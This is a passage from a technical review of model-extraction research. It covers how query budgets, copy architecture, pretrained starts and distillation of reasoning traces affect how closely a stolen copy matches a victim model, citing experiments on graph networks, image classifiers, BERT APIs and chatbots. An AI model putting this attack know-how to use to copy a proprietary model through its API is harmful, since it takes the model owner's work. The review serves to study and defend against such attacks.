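| CS | 15 | 6.7 | 93.9% | 78.4% | 0.83 |
| Reddit | 41 | 2.4 | 94.8% | 82.5% | 0.87 |

Apart from Reddit, the copy reaches a smaller share of its victim's accuracy on datasets with fewer queries per class. Ranking the datasets by query score would give a different order. Physics has about 4.5 times as many items as Photo, and the team used the same fraction of each for training, so 100 queries have a much lower score on Physics, yet the Physics copy came closer to its victim's accuracy. Queries per class are a better predictor here than for Orekondy's victims, probably because the adversary's items come from the same dataset as the victim's. With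 only five datasets, other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

The copy's architecture made a large difference. Podhajski's team reran an earlier attack on Photo with 100 queries and four designs of copy:

| Copy's design | Accuracy on Photo |
|---|---|
| SAGE, the same as the victim | 68.1% |
| GIN | 71.0% |
| GAT | 73.4% |
| GCN | 84.4% |

The copy that shared the victim's architecture was the worst of the four. The team's new attack, which also used a GCN, reached 86.8%. That was 13 points above the best of the first three copies, but 11 of those points came from changing the architecture.

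With a GCN copy and 100 queries on Physics, an earlier attack reached 90.6%, compared with 91.2% for the new one. This weakens the claim that the new attack needs 100 queries on Physics where the best earlier one needed about 5,000. However, the earlier attack had access to the victim's internal representations. On WikiCS, it had higher fidelity than the new attack (81.0% compared with 73.6%) but slightly lower accuracy.

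Architecture mattered at even smaller budgets. On Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, the team made 10 queries to a GAT victim with 80.6% accuracy. The GCN copy averaged 64.3% over three runs, the GIN copy 51.8% and the SAGE copy 46.0%. The standard deviations were between 3 and 7 points, so the GCN copy's lead is fairly clear, but the order of the other two is uncertain.

Papers on graph networks also differ in what they count as a query. Each query in one data-free attack is a generated graph of 250 items, so 100 queries return 25,000 labels. Podhajski and colleagues allowed the attack only 100 labels, and its copies of the SAGE victims were between 13.6% and 55.5% accurate. This is a fair test for a service that limits the number of items, but it doesn't show how well the attack works with the 25,000 labels it was designed for.

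There is much less evidence on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Oliynyk and colleagues reported in August 2025 that none of the 47 papers had used one as the victim or the copy. The most common victim was ResNet-34, in 20 papers, and the most common copy was ResNet-18, in 22.

Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than ResNets, and usually need more data when trained from random weights. Their extraction curves may therefore depend even more on whether the adversary has good public weights. The ResNet results give little basis for predicting the curve of a deployed vision transformer, so its owner should measure it with both pre-trained and from-scratch copies.

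## Experiments on why copies stop improving

An extraction curve can level off below 100% fidelity for at least five reasons. The victim's mistakes may be harder to copy than its correct answers. The queries may differ from the inputs used for testing. The copy may be too small to represent the victim, or training may fail to find the weights that would match it. Chance events during training may also decide some of the copy's answers. An experimenter can isolate each cause with a different test:

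| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's mistakes | Measure fidelity separately where the victim is right and where it is wrong | Much lower fidelity on the mistakes |
| Mismatched queries | Change only the source of the queries | The ceiling moves |
| Copy too small | Change only the copy's size | A larger copy has a higher ceiling |
| Imperfect training | Measure fidelity on the transfer set | The copy disagrees with answers it trained on |
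| Randomness | Train several copies on the same answers | The copies disagree with one another |

### The victim's mistakes

Oliynyk and colleagues measured fidelity separately on their victims' correct and incorrect answers. With 45,000 original images, a ResNet-34 copy matched 98.44% of the correct answers of the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, but only 21.13% of its mistakes. The victim was 93.61% accurate, so the copy's overall fidelity is

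0.9361 × 0.9844 + 0.0639 × 0.2113 = 0.9215 + 0.0135 = 0.935

This equals the 93.5% that the team measured. Of the 6.5 points of disagreement, 5.0 come from the victim's mistakes.

The team also report that when a copy shares its victim's architecture, its fidelity does not exceed the victim's accuracy, and they conclude that this accuracy limits fidelity. But one of their copies with a different architecture, a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet, reached 91.95% fidelity, above SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. Fidelity exceeds the victim's accuracy whenever the copy reproduces more of the victim's mistakes than it misses of the victim's correct answers. Out of 10,000 test photographs, this copy reproduced 160 of SimpleNet's mistakes and missed 141 of its correct answers.

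A margin of 19 photographs could be chance, but Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found a much larger one in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*. They trained a small digit classifier on 200 images, which left it 84% to 86% accurate. They then trained an identical network on the classifier's outputs for the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of these extra characters, the copy agreed with the classifier on over 99% of test images, so it reproduced at least 93% of the classifier's mistakes. The victim's accuracy is therefore not an upper bound on fidelity, although fidelity often levels off near it.

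Oliynyk's copies may have reproduced few mistakes because their transfer sets held the victims' own training images, which the victims would have labelled almost perfectly. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tested how much a copy learns from a victim on such images. They trained a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and distilled it into another ResNet-50 using the same images. As a control, they trained another network from the same starting weights on the true labels alone.

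| Victim's training | Victim's training accuracy | Control's disagreement with victim | Copy's disagreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.98% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| On randomly altered images | 84.0% | 19.6% | 13.6% |

The first victim had fitted its training labels almost perfectly, and distillation brought the copy hardly any closer to it than training on the labels did. The second victim had fitted its labels less well, and distillation brought its copy six points closer than training on the labels did. Agreement on the second victim's mistakes rose by about 12 points, far more than agreement on its correct answers. A copy can therefore learn a victim's mistakes when the victim's answers contain them.

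Oliynyk's results with CINIC-10 images, most of which the victims had not trained on, are consistent with this. The ResNet-18 copy of SimpleNet reproduced 43% of its victim's mistakes when it was made with CINIC-10 images, and 23% when it was made with original images. But the CINIC-10 copy was also less accurate, so it would have shared more of the victim's mistakes anyway.

### Why accuracy can pass the victim's while fidelity stalls

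A copy that corrects one of the victim's mistakes gains accuracy but not fidelity. The next table shows how often the ResNet-34 copy of the from-scratch victim did this. The counts are out of 10,000 test photographs and follow from the accuracies and fidelities that Oliynyk's team published.

| Queries | Only the victim right | Only the copy right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers |
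|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,692 | 266 | 205 | 168 |
| 5,000 | 829 | 322 | 192 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 510 | 340 | 200 | 99 |
| 20,000 | 288 | 400 | 166 | 73 |
| 45,000 | 146 | 452 | 135 | 52 |

Between 20,000 and 45,000 queries, the copy learned another 142 of the victim's correct answers, which raised both its accuracy and its fidelity. It also corrected 52 more of the victim's mistakes, so its accuracy rose by 194 photographs. But it reproduced 31 fewer mistakes, so its fidelity rose by only 111. At 45,000 queries, the copy was right and the victim wrong in 452 of their 650 disagreements.

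If this copy learned the task perfectly, it would disagree with the victim only on the victim's mistakes, so its fidelity would equal the victim's accuracy of 93.61%. This explains why fidelity often levels off near the victim's accuracy when the transfer set has mostly true labels.

Stanton's team distilled a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 into a network with the same architecture and found that adding generated images to the transfer set raised the copy's fidelity but lowered its accuracy. The copy had been more accurate than the victim only because it failed to match it, so its accuracy fell towards the victim's as the match improved. When the victim was instead an ensemble of three ResNet-56s, which was more accurate than the copy, both fidelity and accuracy rose. An adversary who only wants accuracy therefore gains from higher fidelity mainly when the victim is much more accurate than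 a network they could train themselves.

Some accuracy gains in distillation may not come from the victim. In the second TinyImageNet experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the victim's answers with equal probabilities for all 200 classes, but still trained the network partly on the true labels. It was 65.7% accurate, compared with 64.4% for the best distilled copy and 63.9% for the victim. Softer targets can improve accuracy by discouraging overconfidence, even if they contain no information about the image.

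### Queries that stop helping

In *DeepTracer*, a paper on marking models so that owners can recognise copies, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested much larger numbers of queries, running Orekondy's attack on a CIFAR-10 victim with 100,000 to 40 million. The copy's accuracy rose to 74.65% at 1 million queries and then levelled off, about 11 points below the victim's. They attribute this plateau to the victim's limited accuracy and to the size and diversity of the query set.

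The victim's accuracy cannot explain most of the 11-point gap, because the same kind of attack did better with other images. In a separate test, the team gave the copy the same architecture as the victim, which was 85.71% accurate, and changed only the source of the queries.

| Source of queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 81.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.09% |
| NICO (objects in varied settings) | 75.83% |
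| Fashion-MNIST | 31.88% |

The choice of images affected accuracy far more than the copy's architecture did. With CIFAR-10 as the source of images, accuracy varied only between 81.16% and 83.49% across five architectures.

The plateau may also have occurred because the adversary ran out of new images. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, so a million queries from it would send each image 20 times, and most of the answers would be repeats. A generator can keep producing new images, but the copy still plateaus. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) reports that both accuracy and fidelity on CIFAR-10 improve little beyond 10 million queries.

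Soft labels also help less as the transfer set grows. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained identical networks on a victim's probabilities or the true labels. The probabilities added 25.5 points of accuracy with a tenth as many CIFAR-100 images as the victim had trained on, but only 2.1 points with all the images. On CIFAR-10, the gain fell from 6.0 points to 1.5. The gain with few images is larger than Shafran and colleagues found, perhaps because Lanzillotta's team tuned the temperature for each dataset.

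Stanton's team tested whether better queries would remove the ceiling. They split CIFAR-100 in half, trained victim ensembles on one half, and trained copies on the same half, the other half or both. Copies trained on images new to the victim had higher fidelity but lower accuracy than copies trained on the victim's own images. Using both halves worked best, but fidelity still reached only about 85%. Altering the images with rotations, colour changes or blends of two pictures raised fidelity to 86% at most, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature. They conclude that a shortage of labelled images is very unlikely to be the main obstacle. This is less certain than they suggest, because altered versions of the same photographs are a poor substitute for millions of new ones.

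### Copies that are too small

*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) found that small networks could not imitate large ones well, and that a larger or more accurate teacher often produced a worse student. Stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem. An adversary cannot choose how long the victim model was trained, so the obvious remedy is to train a larger copy.

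However, the copies' size does not explain the low fidelity in Stanton's experiments. The copies had the same architecture as their victims, so they could have matched them exactly. When the victim was an ensemble, making the copy larger had very little effect on fidelity.

In Oliynyk's experiments, the effect of the copy's size depended on the victim. With 45,000 original images, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 copies of the victim trained from scratch had almost the same fidelity, 93.40% and 93.50%. For the more accurate, pre-trained victim, the ResNet-34 copy reached 96.84%, compared with 95.44% for the ResNet-18 copy. A copy's size may therefore matter only once other causes of disagreement with the victim are small.

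With enough data, the copy's size can become the main limit on its accuracy. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a language model trained on a large amount of text with a well-chosen teacher does no better than the same model trained on that text without a teacher. This is consistent with the student having reached the limit of what its architecture can represent.

### Imperfect training

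Stanton's team measured fidelity on the transfer set because a copy that does not match the victim's answers there is unlikely to match them on new inputs. After they added 50,000 generated images to CIFAR-100, a copy with the same architecture as its victim agreed with it on 95% of the transfer set but less than 80% of test images. When they rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, agreement on those images fell to about 60%.

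Yet training on these heavily altered images gave the copy better fidelity on test images than training on some milder alterations, which it had fitted more closely. More varied queries provide more information about the victim, but they also make its outputs harder to fit. An adversary who adds queries without improving the training may therefore gain less than expected.

Longer training helped only a little. A ResNet-20 copy of a CIFAR-100 victim with the same architecture agreed with it on 78.95% of the transfer set after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. Typical training uses 100 to 500 passes. Switching from ordinary gradient descent to Adam, another common training method, lowered the agreement.

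One set of weights would certainly have matched this victim: its own. The team started copies from blends of the victim's final weights and random ones:

starting weights = λ × victim's weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on different weights that matched the victim poorly. At 0.375, the copy reached nearly 100% agreement on the transfer set. A good solution therefore existed, but training found it only when it started nearby. Starting the copy from the victim's initial weights did not help, since test fidelity was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights.

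Much longer training may still remove a ceiling on accuracy. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, gave the victim and the copy the same altered images and trained the copy for far longer than usual. The copy eventually matched the victim's accuracy on every dataset they show, though it was still well short after 100 passes through the training data. This doesn't contradict Stanton's results, because two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. It does mean that a copy's accuracy may keep rising after the adversary stops making queries.

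### Randomness in training

Even with a fixed transfer set, chance affects the copy's starting weights and the order of its examples. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. Jagielski and colleagues measured the combined effect on Fashion-MNIST by training copies on the same victim's answers, with ten runs for each setting. They compared the copies on test images, adversarial examples made by changing each pixel by up to about a tenth of its range, and random inputs.

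| Kept the same in every run | Agreement on test images | Adversarial examples | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither starting weights nor order | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Order of examples | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement on test images by only 0.3 points. The remaining disagreement came from the processors, whose tiny rounding differences grow over many training steps. An adversary who learned the victim's random seeds would therefore gain almost nothing on ordinary images.

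The team conclude that even an adversary with the victim's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity. That limit depends on what the figures measure. The paper's text describes them as agreement among the ten copies, but the table's caption calls them fidelity to the victim. If they are agreement among copies, the limit is looser, because two copies that each disagree with the victim on a share d of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 2d. Disagreement of 6.6% between copies therefore implies an average disagreement with the victim of at least 3.3%, so average fidelity could be as high as 96.7%.

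The test also used a single transfer set, so it cannot show whether more queries would reduce the effect. Stanton's digit copies exceeded 99% fidelity despite the randomness in training, which suggests that more queries can help. Chance probably matters most where the victim's answers don't determine how the copy behaves. This would explain why agreement was much lower on random inputs, which look nothing like the transfer set.

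*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* tests how much copies can differ while still closely matching the target's answers. For each attack, the researchers made variants of a reference copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units, with 5,000 variants at each of ten levels. On a task that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, variants with 1% to 3% of units switched off still had high fidelity, and even the most different one disagreed with the reference copy on only 8% to 10% of people. But between 20% and 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one variant. These percentages are partly due to the number of variants, because 5,000 models that each change a few predictions can together change the predictions for most people.

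## Experiments with language models

Unlike a classifier, a language model outputs text, which it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. An adversary who receives only the text sees the chosen tokens but not their probabilities.

### Training on text and counting the budget

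The adversary trains the copy to predict the victim's answer token by token. If the prompt is x and the answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the copy gives a token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. A copy that gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Each position works like a hard-label query to a classifier with one class per vocabulary entry. Because the victim draws its tokens at random, asking the same question again can bring new information.

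One query therefore returns many labels, and the number depends on the victim. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. On 2024 mathematics contest problems, the model used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens. The same prompts would return about twelve times as many tokens from the first model and, at the same price per token, cost about twelve times as much.

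Researchers measure budgets in prompts, tokens or money. *BRIDGE* (2025) counts calls to the victim but not computation on the copier's own machines. The number of training examples can differ from all of these. *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (2025) expands 90 examples to 900 by rewording the prompts, so the larger set contains no new problems. An extraction curve for a language model is hard to interpret unless its horizontal axis is labelled with the quantity being measured.

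### Nonsense queries to BERT models

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) contains some of the first curves for language tasks. The victims and copies both started from BERT, a network that Google had pretrained on a large body of text and released. One victim judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (SST2), one judged whether a sentence followed from another (MNLI), one picked out the answer to a question from a paragraph (SQuAD), and one answered yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), so none of them wrote free text.

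The team used nonsense queries, some of which were strings of random words. Others paired a real Wikipedia paragraph with a question made of words drawn at random from it, or replaced three words of a Wikipedia sentence with random ones. The table shows the accuracy of copies made with the Wikipedia-based queries. SQuAD scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

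| Queries, as a multiple of the victim's training set | SST2 | MNLI | SQuAD | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.6% | 68.0% | 72.4 | 62.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 75.9% | 83.8 | 64.7% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 77.8% | 86.1 | 66.8% |
| 2 | 91.6% | 78.9% | 87.4 | 67.6% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 79.7% | 88.4 | 69.8% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 79.3% | 89.4 | 70.3% |
| Victim | 93.1% | 85.8% | 90.6 | 76.1% |
| BERT trained on a tenth of the real data | 90.4% | 81.9% | 84.1 | 63.3% |

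The four copies level off at very different numbers of queries. The sentiment copy stopped improving by about 34,000 queries, less than two points below its victim. The MNLI copy levelled off at around two million, six points below its victim. The SQuAD copy still gained a point when the number of queries doubled from 440,000 to 880,000. With 943 queries, the BoolQ copy scored 62.1%, no better than always giving the more common answer. With 471,350 queries, it reached 72.7%.

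Krishna and colleagues estimate the cost of their most expensive attack at around $500. Their estimates come to roughly a dollar per thousand queries, so the 3.9 million queries at the end of the MNLI curve would cost about $3,900.

The last row of the table compares the attack with training on real data. On MNLI, 39,000 real sentence pairs with true labels produced a better model than millions of nonsense queries. On SQuAD, reaching 84 F1 took about five times as many queries as real questions, and reaching 89 took between ten and twenty times as many. The attack's main advantage is that the adversary needs no data from the task.

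Many of the victim's answers to nonsense queries depend on the random seed used in training. The team trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their seeds. Their answers agreed at 90.4 F1 on real test questions, but at only 53.0 on the Wikipedia-based nonsense and 41.2 on random words. Copies trained on queries where the five victims agreed were more accurate, particularly when the number of queries was small. An adversary can query only one victim, so it would need another way to select queries, such as agreement among several copies.

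When the victim returned only the top class instead of probabilities, the copies scored less than a point lower on each of the three classification tasks. Atli and colleagues also found small losses for some image classifiers with few classes when victim and copy shared pretrained weights.

### Imitating a chatbot

Copying a general assistant is a much broader task. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of ChatGPT on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of its answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted publicly. The base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 7 or 13 billion.

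Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the ratings stayed flat as the training data grew. On tests of exam knowledge (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) and programming (HumanEval), more data improved scores little, and some scores fell below those of the starting model. Using a larger starting model improved scores on all three tests.

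Style behaved differently. The team compared each copy's answers with ChatGPT's, and also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first:

| Measure | LLaMA before copying | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
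| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows the scores a perfect copy would get. Experiments with image classifiers don't need this baseline, but ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so even a perfect copy would score only 49.2 for word overlap. Against this baseline, the copy had matched ChatGPT's tone by 20 million tokens and nearly matched its use of lists by 150 million. The crowd workers apparently gave a lot of weight to these qualities, and many would not have spotted factual errors.

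Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked far better. The team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions, and trained copies only on those.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT, the victim, scored 31, so training on the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between it and the larger LLaMA. Some of this gain may come from answer format, because the test gives credit only for an exact match. This favours a model trained on answers of a few words and penalises one trained to chat. The same effect could explain part of the drop with broad data, which Gudibande and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between conversations and the tests.

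Their main finding therefore holds for the case they tested: broad imitation from modest starting models, with perhaps a thousandth as much text as pretraining uses. It does not show that imitation transfers only style. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between broad and narrow copying. They note that copying an assistant's general behaviour typically takes substantially more queries because the prompts have to span many subjects, whereas an adversary who wants one valuable skill can use every query to copy it.

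### A scaling law in tokens

How much text would broad copying need? The most systematic measurements come from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, whose authors at Apple and Oxford trained students with 143 million parameters or more on up to 512 billion tokens. They score a model by its loss on real text, the average of −ln q over tokens, where lower is better. Their formula for the student's loss is

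L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach if it trained on D tokens of ordinary text without a teacher. The team predict this loss from a separate formula. The middle factor compares L_T with L̃_S. The other letters are constants fitted to 697 training runs.

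Take a student with a billion parameters, a teacher with a loss of 2.2 and 20 billion tokens. Without the teacher, the student would reach a loss of 2.37. With the published constants, the three factors after L_T come to 0.134, 0.387 and 2.257. Their product is 0.117, so the distilled student's loss is about 2.32. Repeating the calculation with more tokens gives:

| Tokens | Loss with the teacher | Excess over the teacher | Loss without the teacher |
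|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.32 | 0.117 | 2.37 |
| 100 billion | 2.25 | 0.050 | 2.24 |
| 500 billion | 2.22 | 0.022 | 2.16 |

With 20 billion training tokens, the distilled student has a lower loss than a student trained on ordinary text. With 100 billion, the student trained on ordinary text does slightly better, because the distilled student is approaching its teacher's loss, which doesn't limit the other student. The distilled student's excess loss over its teacher falls with a local exponent of about 0.5. Copies of image classifiers gave similar exponents, but those described disagreement rather than loss, so the match may be a coincidence.

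The formula has limits as a model of extraction. It never allows a student to beat its teacher, since every term added to L_T is positive, but some students in the experiments did. The students also started from random weights and were trained on the teacher's full probabilities at every position of existing web pages. An adversary usually sees only sampled text, which should slow learning, but can start from a public model, which should speed it up. Twenty billion tokens is still a useful indication of scale. It is 133 times the size of the largest ChatGPT dataset above, or about 2.3 million answers as long as DeepSeek-R1's contest solutions.

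In the same experiments, students trained only on the teacher's single most likely token became overconfident, and training on more tokens increased the error in their confidence. Students that saw all the teacher's probabilities became better calibrated with more tokens. A service that always returns its most likely token would give an adversary the same harmful kind of label. Sampled text should avoid the problem, because over many answers the tokens appear in proportion to their probabilities.

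### Learning from reasoning traces

Since 2025, much of the evidence has come from models trained on reasoning traces, the written working that some models produce before an answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own model, DeepSeek-R1, in this way, training several public models on 800,000 of R1's samples with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the share of problems each model solved on four benchmarks: AIME 2024 (a contest for strong secondary-school students), MATH-500 (easier contest problems), GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

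| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

All the copies learned from the same amount of data, so their scores show the effect of model size, not of the number of queries. The smallest copy reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% on programming. Every score was only a few points higher at 32 billion parameters than at 14 billion.

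At about the same time, a group based mainly at Stanford asked how few traces would do. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces and answers from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, and published the dataset. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also trained on their full pool of 59,000 examples and on 1,000 chosen at random, and collected scores for models from other groups. Together these give a rough curve for models with 32 billion parameters:

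| Training examples | Victim | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000, random | Gemini | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000, selected | Gemini | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 59,000 | Gemini | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| 17,000 (Bespoke-32B) | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| 800,000 (DeepSeek's own) | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

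The 1,000 selected examples did almost as well as all 59,000. The team discarded questions that two public models could already answer, then selected from the rest across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces.

This is a striking result about training data, but it is misleading about queries, because the team had already obtained all 59,000 traces from Gemini and used their lengths to select among them. On an extraction curve, the 50.0% belongs at 59,029 queries. The random selection is a better guide to what an adversary could achieve with about 1,000 queries, and it gained only 10 points on AIME instead of 23. A real adversary would probably gain somewhere between the two, because it could filter for difficulty and subject without querying the victim.

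AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The scores for the selected examples and the full pool differ by one problem, and the team's 95% interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the two smallest DeepSeek copies and found AIME scores of 28.7% and 52.3%, close to the published ones, with spreads of about 5 and 6 points.

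The choice of victim seems to matter more than these differences. Gemini solved 60.0% of the AIME problems, so the s1 copies were near their victim's level. Both copies of the stronger R1 scored higher than Gemini. The copy trained on 800,000 R1 examples scored 9.3 points higher on AIME than the one trained on 17,000, or about 1.7 points per doubling, though the two models came from different groups and may have differed in other ways. The s1 team later replaced its Gemini traces with R1 traces, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

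A copy's score also depends on how long it reasons. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% by making it continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. This was a larger gain than the other 58,000 traces produced, and it required no queries.

### How much the pretrained start explains

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had already learned to reason during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. This fits well with the fact that only 53.6% of the traces led to a correct answer, since the copy can hardly have learned mathematical facts from them. It may have learned mainly to work at length and check its steps.

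DeepSeek ran an experiment that is close to a baseline with no victim model. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, rather than on R1's traces, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) confirms that this model and the distilled one started from the same base model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
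|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no traces | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 800,000 R1 traces | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

On MATH-500, the base model could reach nearly the same score without R1, so pretraining explains most of the result. The traces added 26 points on AIME and 17 on programming. Bringing out ability the model already had is a poor explanation for gains that large, unless reinforcement learning left much of that ability unused. The s1 model's 50.0% on AIME is close to the 47.0% from reinforcement learning. This would fit a curve on which the first thousand traces mostly bring out existing ability and later traces add to it, but two scores from different training methods are weak evidence.

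Results from the smaller models support the same conclusion. *A Sober Look* tested the two Qwen2.5-Math base models that DeepSeek used to make its smallest copies, along with versions that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions.

| Version | AIME 2024, 1.5 billion | AIME 2024, 7 billion | MATH-500, 1.5 billion | MATH-500, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11.3% | 20.7% | 51.7% | 64.3% |
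| Instruction-tuned | 12.0% | 15.7% | 74.7% | 82.9% |
| R1-distilled | 28.7% | 52.3% | 84.9% | 94.1% |

The smallest distilled model scored 33 points higher on MATH-500 than its base model, but ordinary instruction tuning accounts for 23 of those points, which leaves about 10 for R1. On AIME, instruction tuning had no clear effect on either model, so nearly all of the gain came from R1's traces. Comparing a copy only with its raw base model therefore overstates what the victim supplied, mostly on the easier tests.

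A stronger base model also gains more from each trace. With the same 800,000 examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter copy closed about a quarter of the gap between its base model and R1 on AIME, and the 7-billion-parameter copy closed about half. *BRIDGE* describes the resulting problem for models of a billion parameters or fewer, which need the most supervision to follow a large teacher but cannot get it with a small query budget.

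The clearest demonstration that pretraining helps extraction is still from 2019, when Krishna's team replaced BERT as the copy with QANet, a much smaller network that had ready-made word vectors but no other pretraining. Trained on real SQuAD questions with the victim's answers, QANet reached 79.5 F1, so it could learn the task fairly well. With the Wikipedia-based nonsense, it reached only 58.9, a drop of over 20 points, while BERT dropped only 4.5. The networks also differ in size and design, but a pretrained model clearly needs to learn much less from its queries.

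The copy can start from a different pretrained model than the victim did. Krishna's copies scored higher when they started from the larger of two BERT models, even when the victim used the smaller one, and higher still with XLNet, a stronger model from outside the BERT family. Oliynyk and colleagues found similar results for image classifiers. As public models improve, an adversary should be able to reach a given score with fewer queries, even if the victim stays the same.

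### When more queries do not help

The October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares attacks using the same models and evaluation. The victim is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the team treat as a service that returns only text, and the copies start from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows six attacks with 1,000 queries each. Text similarity measures how closely the copy's answers to open-ended prompts match the victim's, and a higher score means a closer match.

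| Attack | MMLU (exam knowledge) | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Average of six tasks | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 58.6% | 84.8% | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | 58.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | 63.4% | 77.5% | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | 58.5% | 84.1% | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | 46.4% | 84.5% | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | 35.1% | 86.1% | 55.8% | 0.148 |

SeqKD trains on the victim's answers, using the loss given earlier, and none of the more elaborate methods clearly beats it on average. Results vary widely by skill, however. GAD, which trains the copy against a second network trained to distinguish the copy's answers from the victim's, was best at arithmetic but far behind on exam knowledge. Model Leeching trains only on the answer extracted from each of the victim's responses. Its copy solved as many problems as SeqKD's, but its wording was nothing like the victim's,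 the reverse of what happened with the ChatGPT copies.

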